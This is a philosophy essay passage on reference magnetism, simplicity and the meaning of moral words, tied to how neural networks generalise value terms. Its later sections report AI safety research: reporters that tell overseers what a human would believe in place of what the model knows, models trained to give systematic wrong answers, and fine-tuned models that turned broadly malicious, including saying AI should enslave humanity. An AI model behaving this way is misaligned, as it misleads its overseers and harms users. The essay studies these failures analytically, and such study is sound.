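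Ordinary training on labelled examples already does something similar, with the network's learned simplicity prior as the penalty, although nobody writes out the list.

### Why some moral realists want magnets

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment challenges many forms of this view. People on Twin Earth use "morally permissible" to guide and criticise conduct, as we do, but their judgements depend more on the consequences of acts than ours do. If use alone fixes reference, their word and ours probably stand for different properties. So when we call an act impermissible and they call it permissible, we could both be right, even though we seem to disagree.

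Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson's *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (2016) answers with magnetism. If one highly natural property lies close enough to both patterns of use, both words refer to it. Here is an example with invented numbers, all in bits.

| Property | Our exceptions | Their exceptions | Complexity | Our total | Their total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
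| Closest to our use | 100 | 900 | 400 | 500 | 1,300 |
| Highly natural | 250 | 250 | 100 | 350 | 350 |
| Closest to their use | 900 | 100 | 400 | 1,300 | 500 |

Both communities refer to the natural property, although another property fits each community's use better. If the other two properties had a complexity of only 200 bits, each community would refer to the one closest to its own use, and the disagreement would disappear. A magnet therefore has to be able to override the facts about use, not just break ties. *Reference Magnetism* makes this point about similar arguments by Weatherson and Sider.

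Magnetism might also help non-naturalists, who think that goodness is a basic property outside the subject matter of any science ("natural" has its ordinary scientific sense here, not Lewis's). Suikkanen (2017) asks in *Non-Naturalism and Reference* how the word "good" could refer to such a property. Suppose D₁ is a complete scientific description of one possible good thing, D₂ of another, and so on. Everything good has the property of fitting D₁ or D₂ or one of the rest. Nothing else has it, because two things can't differ in goodness without some other difference. So whatever we truly say about goodness is equally true of this disjunctive property.

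Suikkanen argues that goodness is a single respect in which things can be similar, while a disjunction of the scientific descriptions of good things is not. A just global distribution of resources and Mary's helping her elderly aunt with the shopping are both good, but their scientific descriptions have little in common. The same argument excludes grue-like rivals, such as being good in our part of the universe and cruel elsewhere.

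Naturalness doesn't explain why "good" refers to goodness and not to rightness, since non-naturalists presumably take both to be perfectly natural in Lewis's sense. Suikkanen suggests that platitudes connecting moral words, such as "rights impose duties", could help separate them.

A detector couldn't confirm any of this. Goodness and the disjunction apply to exactly the same possible things, so they correspond to a single function from cases to answers, and a network's learned complexity is a property of that function. The detector would give both the same score, even if one were perfectly natural and the other gerrymandered. This doesn't harm the extension procedure, because the two properties apply to the same new cases.

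### An argument for rule utilitarianism

Magnetism might also help to choose between moral theories. Mokriski (2020), in *The Eligibility of Rule Utilitarianism*, compares three accounts of permissible action:

- Act utilitarianism: an act is permissible if no available alternative would produce more well-being.
- Rossian pluralism, named after W. D. Ross: we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, and an act is permissible if it violates none of them without being justified by a weightier one.
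- Rule utilitarianism: an act is permissible if it is allowed by the rules that would be expected to produce the most well-being if people in general internalised them.

Mokriski starts from the vague thought that we should promote the good, and asks five questions about it. Are some acts off limits even when they would do good? Is there a limit to how much good we must do? Is anything besides well-being worth promoting for its own sake? May we favour those close to us? Does it matter who gets the benefits? Most people would answer yes to all five. Act utilitarianism implies that the answer to all five is no, so it has a short definition but fits ordinary judgement poorly.

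Pluralism fits much better, but each consideration it accepts makes the definition longer. The definition needs a list of forbidden kinds of act, a list of exceptions for each, an amount of good that counts as enough, and weights for different goods, relationships and claims. Many of these details are arbitrary. For example, a slightly larger or smaller required amount of good would have done nearly as well.

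Rule utilitarianism is supposed to give the same five answers without writing them into the definition. For example, a rule against breaking promises promotes trust, and a rule that demanded constant sacrifice would be very hard to teach. So a fairly short principle, together with facts about human psychology, produces something close to ordinary morality. Mokriski claims only that this balances use and eligibility better than the other two theories do, not that it is the best possible balance.

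The argument measures simplicity by the length and arbitrariness of definitions in ordinary language, which Mokriski takes to be a good guide to definitions in perfectly natural terms. Ranking the theories by learned complexity would probably give a different order. To apply rule utilitarianism from its definition, a network would have to compare whole moral codes and forecast the effects of a society adopting each one. The property that rule utilitarianism defines, like the property of having an encrypted file that begins with a 1, has a short definition but takes an enormous amount of computation to apply.

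Pluralism, by contrast, resembles a threshold function, which networks learn easily. If twenty considerations can each be present or absent, a typical way of weighing them takes about 340 bits to specify by Xie's formula. But about 40 well-chosen examples are enough, on average, to distinguish it from every other weighting. Real duties interact in more complicated ways, so this is only a rough guide.

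A network could avoid the forecasting by memorising the rules that rule utilitarianism recommends. But then it would have learned something like pluralism, and it would keep applying them in circumstances where they no longer did any good. Mokriski thinks that judgements about far-fetched cases matter less for reference than judgements about familiar ones. That is reasonable for a theory of meaning, but the extension procedure is meant to handle unfamiliar cases.

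Mokriski also sets aside rival definitions on which "permissible" means roughly "allowed by the moral framework that an idealised person would endorse". Such a definition is equally long whichever framework that person would endorse, so eligibility gives no reason to prefer one moral theory to another. A less idealised version of this property is the main danger for the extension procedure.

### What a hundred mistakes cost

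Suppose researchers collect 10,000 judgements about whether actions are wrong, and the labellers make 100 mistakes, perhaps because they overlook harms to people whom the descriptions barely mention. The intended property, being wrong, matches only 9,900 of the judgements, while the property of being what these labellers would call wrong matches all 10,000.

To record the exceptions to the intended property, one has to specify which 100 of the 10,000 cases they are. The number of ways to choose 100 cases gives the cost:

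log₂ (10,000 choose 100) ≈ 803 bits

The labeller property therefore wins if specifying it takes less than about 800 bits more than specifying the intended property. That is about a hundred characters of plain text, which is too short to describe human psychology. But a network trained on human writing already has to predict what people will say, so it may need only a short instruction to use that ability. Alternatively, the network could keep the intended property and add a short exception, such as "unless the description barely mentions the victim".

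Mistakes favour the labeller property only if they follow a pattern. If some mistakes come from pressing the wrong key, no model of the labellers' opinions will predict them.

| Mistakes that follow a pattern | Random mistakes | Bits saved by the labeller property |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | about 280 |
| 100 | 0 | about 800 |

Collecting more judgements of the same kind makes things worse. With 100,000 judgements and the same rate of patterned mistakes, recording the exceptions takes about 8,070 bits, while a model of the labellers takes no more bits than before. More careful judgements help, since 10 mistakes in 10,000 judgements take only about 111 bits to record.

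One could object that the labellers can't be so systematically mistaken, because their use of "wrong" helps to determine what it means. If they persistently ignore certain victims, perhaps their word stands for a property that excludes those victims. But a reference magnet is supposed to make it possible for a whole community to be mistaken. If the procedure always chooses the property that reproduces the community's judgements, it can't correct them.

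### Translating knowledge or predicting an answer

The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a general version of this danger. In its main example, a network controls a vault that contains a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will record. Researchers train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can check its answers only when people can tell what happened.

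A direct translator is a reporter that puts into words what the network represents about the diamond. A human simulator is a reporter that works out what a person watching the recording would believe and reports that instead. They agree as long as the recording accurately shows whether the diamond is there. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

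A preference for simplicity may not select the direct translator, because the network could represent the vault in terms very unlike ours, and translating from those terms might be complicated. The complexity of a human simulator depends more on the people it simulates, so it need not grow as the network's representation of the world becomes stranger. Any mistakes in the training answers favour the human simulator further, by the calculation above.

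A reporter's answers are harder to check when they involve value words than when they describe the diamond. Nobody disputes what it is for a diamond to be in a vault, so researchers can stage a theft and check the reporter's answer. For wrongness, they have only human judgement to check against, so they can't test whether the reporter would identify a wrong that everyone has overlooked.

Experiments where researchers do know the answer have given mixed results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They fitted linear readouts to the models' internal activity in Alice's cases and applied them to Bob's. The best method closed 75% of the gap between the two, even on questions harder than those used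 to fit it. So a model can contain the right answer in a readable form while giving a different one. But this method started from correct labels for Alice's cases, and nobody can guarantee correct labels for the word "wrong".

In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues studied methods that search, without labels, for a feature that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, as truth should. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the methods often found Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. An opinion can be as consistent as the truth, and in those texts it was more prominent.

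### Why broad misalignment can be easier to learn

More recent experiments show that language models have learned at least one evaluative distinction that is easy to extend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice in unrelated conversations and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity. This effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same. The effect was therefore related to the apparent intention behind the code and not simply to its flaws.

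In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and other narrow kinds of harmful advice, even when the models had only half a billion weights. The medical examples fit both "give harmful medical advice" and "give harmful answers". Most people would have expected a model to learn the narrower behaviour, since that was all it was trained to do.

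In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. They trained a narrowly misaligned model by penalising changes to its behaviour on other subjects. A narrow solution exists, then, but the broad one fitted the training examples better, was more robust to random disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text. On these measures, being harmful is simpler for the model to learn than being harmful about medicine.

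Lewis's count gives the same result, because "harmful and about medicine" adds a clause to "harmful". This is more encouraging than the failures with parity and digits, because the model generalised from its training cases using a property that people also recognise as unified. A procedure for extending value words needs networks to generalise in this way.

But the simple property may be a property of characters rather than acts. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced much of the effect to features for types of persona. One of the most important responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. A model that has learned to write like a villain has learned what people portray as villainous. Fiction contains many scheming poisoners and far fewer well-meaning officials who do great harm through a bad policy, so a villain feature would probably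 be a poor guide to whether such officials act wrongly.

These experiments also can't separate "harmful" from "what people would call harmful", because the training advice was both. Researchers could separate the two by training one model on advice that experts know is dangerous but most people think is safe, and another on safe advice that most people think is dangerous. If broad misalignment appeared only in the second model, the feature would be tracking human opinion about harm rather than harm itself.

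### A ranking that comes from a language like ours

If learned rankings reflect human writing so heavily, perhaps eligibility should too. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, considers this possibility under the name "parochial eligibility". Parochial eligibility keeps Lewis's method but measures the length of definitions in a language such as English, where shoes and string have very short definitions.

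This view suits a learned ranking better than Lewis's view does. A trained network's features can replace the English vocabulary, and it isn't a problem that those features come from human photographs and text. The view also fits Chalmers's doubt that we have much reason to believe in magnets that work independently of our cognitive apparatus.

Williams raises several objections to using plain English:

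- Arbitrariness: nothing seems to favour English over Swahili, or English in 2000 over English in 1900, which had no word for a spork.
- Circularity: English contains words such as "refers" and "true", so a theory that uses all of English to explain reference takes reference for granted.
- Imperialism: if another community's colour word covers slightly bluer shades than "green" does, the theory may wrongly assign it the property green, because English has no short definition of the shifted range.
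- Remote cases: people in a world made of unfamiliar stuff could surely refer to things around them, but English may have no way to define those things.

He repairs the view by improving the language, which means removing words for relations such as referring and believing, adding words for all the neighbouring shades, and dropping words that rest on confusions. Networks have an advantage with the neighbouring shades because, if a feature varies smoothly from yellow to blue, moving the boundary of "green" a little takes only a few bits.

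Removing words for belief would also make "what the labellers would call wrong" much harder to define, as the extension procedure requires. But it would remove too much, because lying involves saying what one believes to be false, and murder differs from an accident partly in what the killer intended. It is also unclear how one could remove a network's ability to predict human opinions, since the network needs it to predict human writing.

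The repair for confused words shows how value words differ from scientific ones. Before the twentieth century, physicists used "mass" in a way that fitted both rest mass and a relativistic quantity that grows with an object's energy. Stated in ordinary English, the theory predicts only that "mass" refers to mass, which is true but uninformative. If physicists now know that rest mass is the explanatory quantity, the improved language has a word for it, and the theory predicts that earlier physicists were talking about rest mass all along. For "wrong" or "just", there is no agreed improvement. A utilitarian and a pluralist would revise English differently, each making their favoured property the reference magnet.

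Williams accepts that some of these choices are conventional, like which side of the road people drive on. Following Hartry Field, he argues that if the rest of our theories depend only on when whole sentences are true, the choice between ordinary reference and a permuted version of it is a matter of convenience. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* adds that a miscellaneous list of magnets is objectionable only if reference explains something that a list couldn't.

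This defence doesn't extend to rival rankings of value properties. Two networks trained on different text might classify every act in the data the same way but differ on copying a dead singer's voice. They would then give different truth conditions to "copying her voice was wrong", and the choice between them would affect what people did, so by Williams's own test it isn't merely conventional.

### Who sets the weight of simplicity

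The procedure also needs a weight, w, for simplicity relative to use. Each property's total is then its exceptions plus w times its complexity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that act utilitarianism has 900 bits of exceptions and 40 of complexity, rule utilitarianism 400 and 150, and pluralism 50 and 900.

| Weight of simplicity (w) | Act utilitarianism | Rule utilitarianism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
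| 0.1 | 904 | 415 | 140 |
| 1 | 940 | 550 | 950 |
| 10 | 1,300 | 1,900 | 9,050 |

With the judgements and the ranking held fixed, the choice of weight w determines which moral theory the procedure returns: pluralism if w is below about 0.47, Mokriski's theory if w is between about 0.47 and 4.5, and act utilitarianism if w is above about 4.5.

An objection from the philosopher Jared Warren suggests that the true weight is zero. He grants that some properties are more natural than others, but argues that their supposed force on reference is arbitrarily weak, and that the best explanation is that it doesn't exist. For example, if speakers consistently apply the bluish colour word to a slightly shifted range of shades, it seems to stand for that range, even if a more natural property is very close by. Making the shift smaller doesn't seem to change this, so a defender of magnetism has to keep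 lowering the weight.

A very weak force could still break ties, which is enough to exclude permuted interpretations and grue. It isn't enough for Moral Twin Earth or for labellers' mistakes, where the natural property has to be selected despite fitting worse. Mokriski points out that without the stronger force, there may be no fact about what "permissible" applies to where a community's moral judgements are divided, and many disputes with other communities would be merely verbal. Realists won't welcome these results, but they aren't evidence that the force exists.

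Minimum description length measures exceptions and complexity in the same unit and so sets w to 1, but the number of exceptions depends on how many judgements someone collects. With ten times as many judgements and the same rates of disagreement, rule utilitarianism's total in the example rises to 4,150 bits and pluralism's to only 1,400. Collecting ten times as much data has the same effect on the ranking as dividing w by ten. A community's use of a word, unlike a survey, has no definite number of judgements, so description length provides no definite weight for a theory of meaning.

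Engineers usually choose such a weight by testing which setting best predicts judgements held back from training. Here the held-back judgements come from the same labellers and contain the same systematic mistakes, so the test would favour a weight that selects the labeller property. Testing against the judgements of people who have had more time and information would be better, though someone would have to decide whose considered judgements count.

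Even a correct weight might not settle what to do. The philosopher Sharon Street has described communities with very different evaluative outlooks, and Timothy Williamson replies that one community's predicates may be more natural than another's. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts this reply as far as it goes, but holds that the underlying problem is about action rather than truth or reference. If a detector showed that our word "wrong" stood for one property and another community's word stood for a slightly less natural one, both communities could accept the result and still disagree about which property to avoid.
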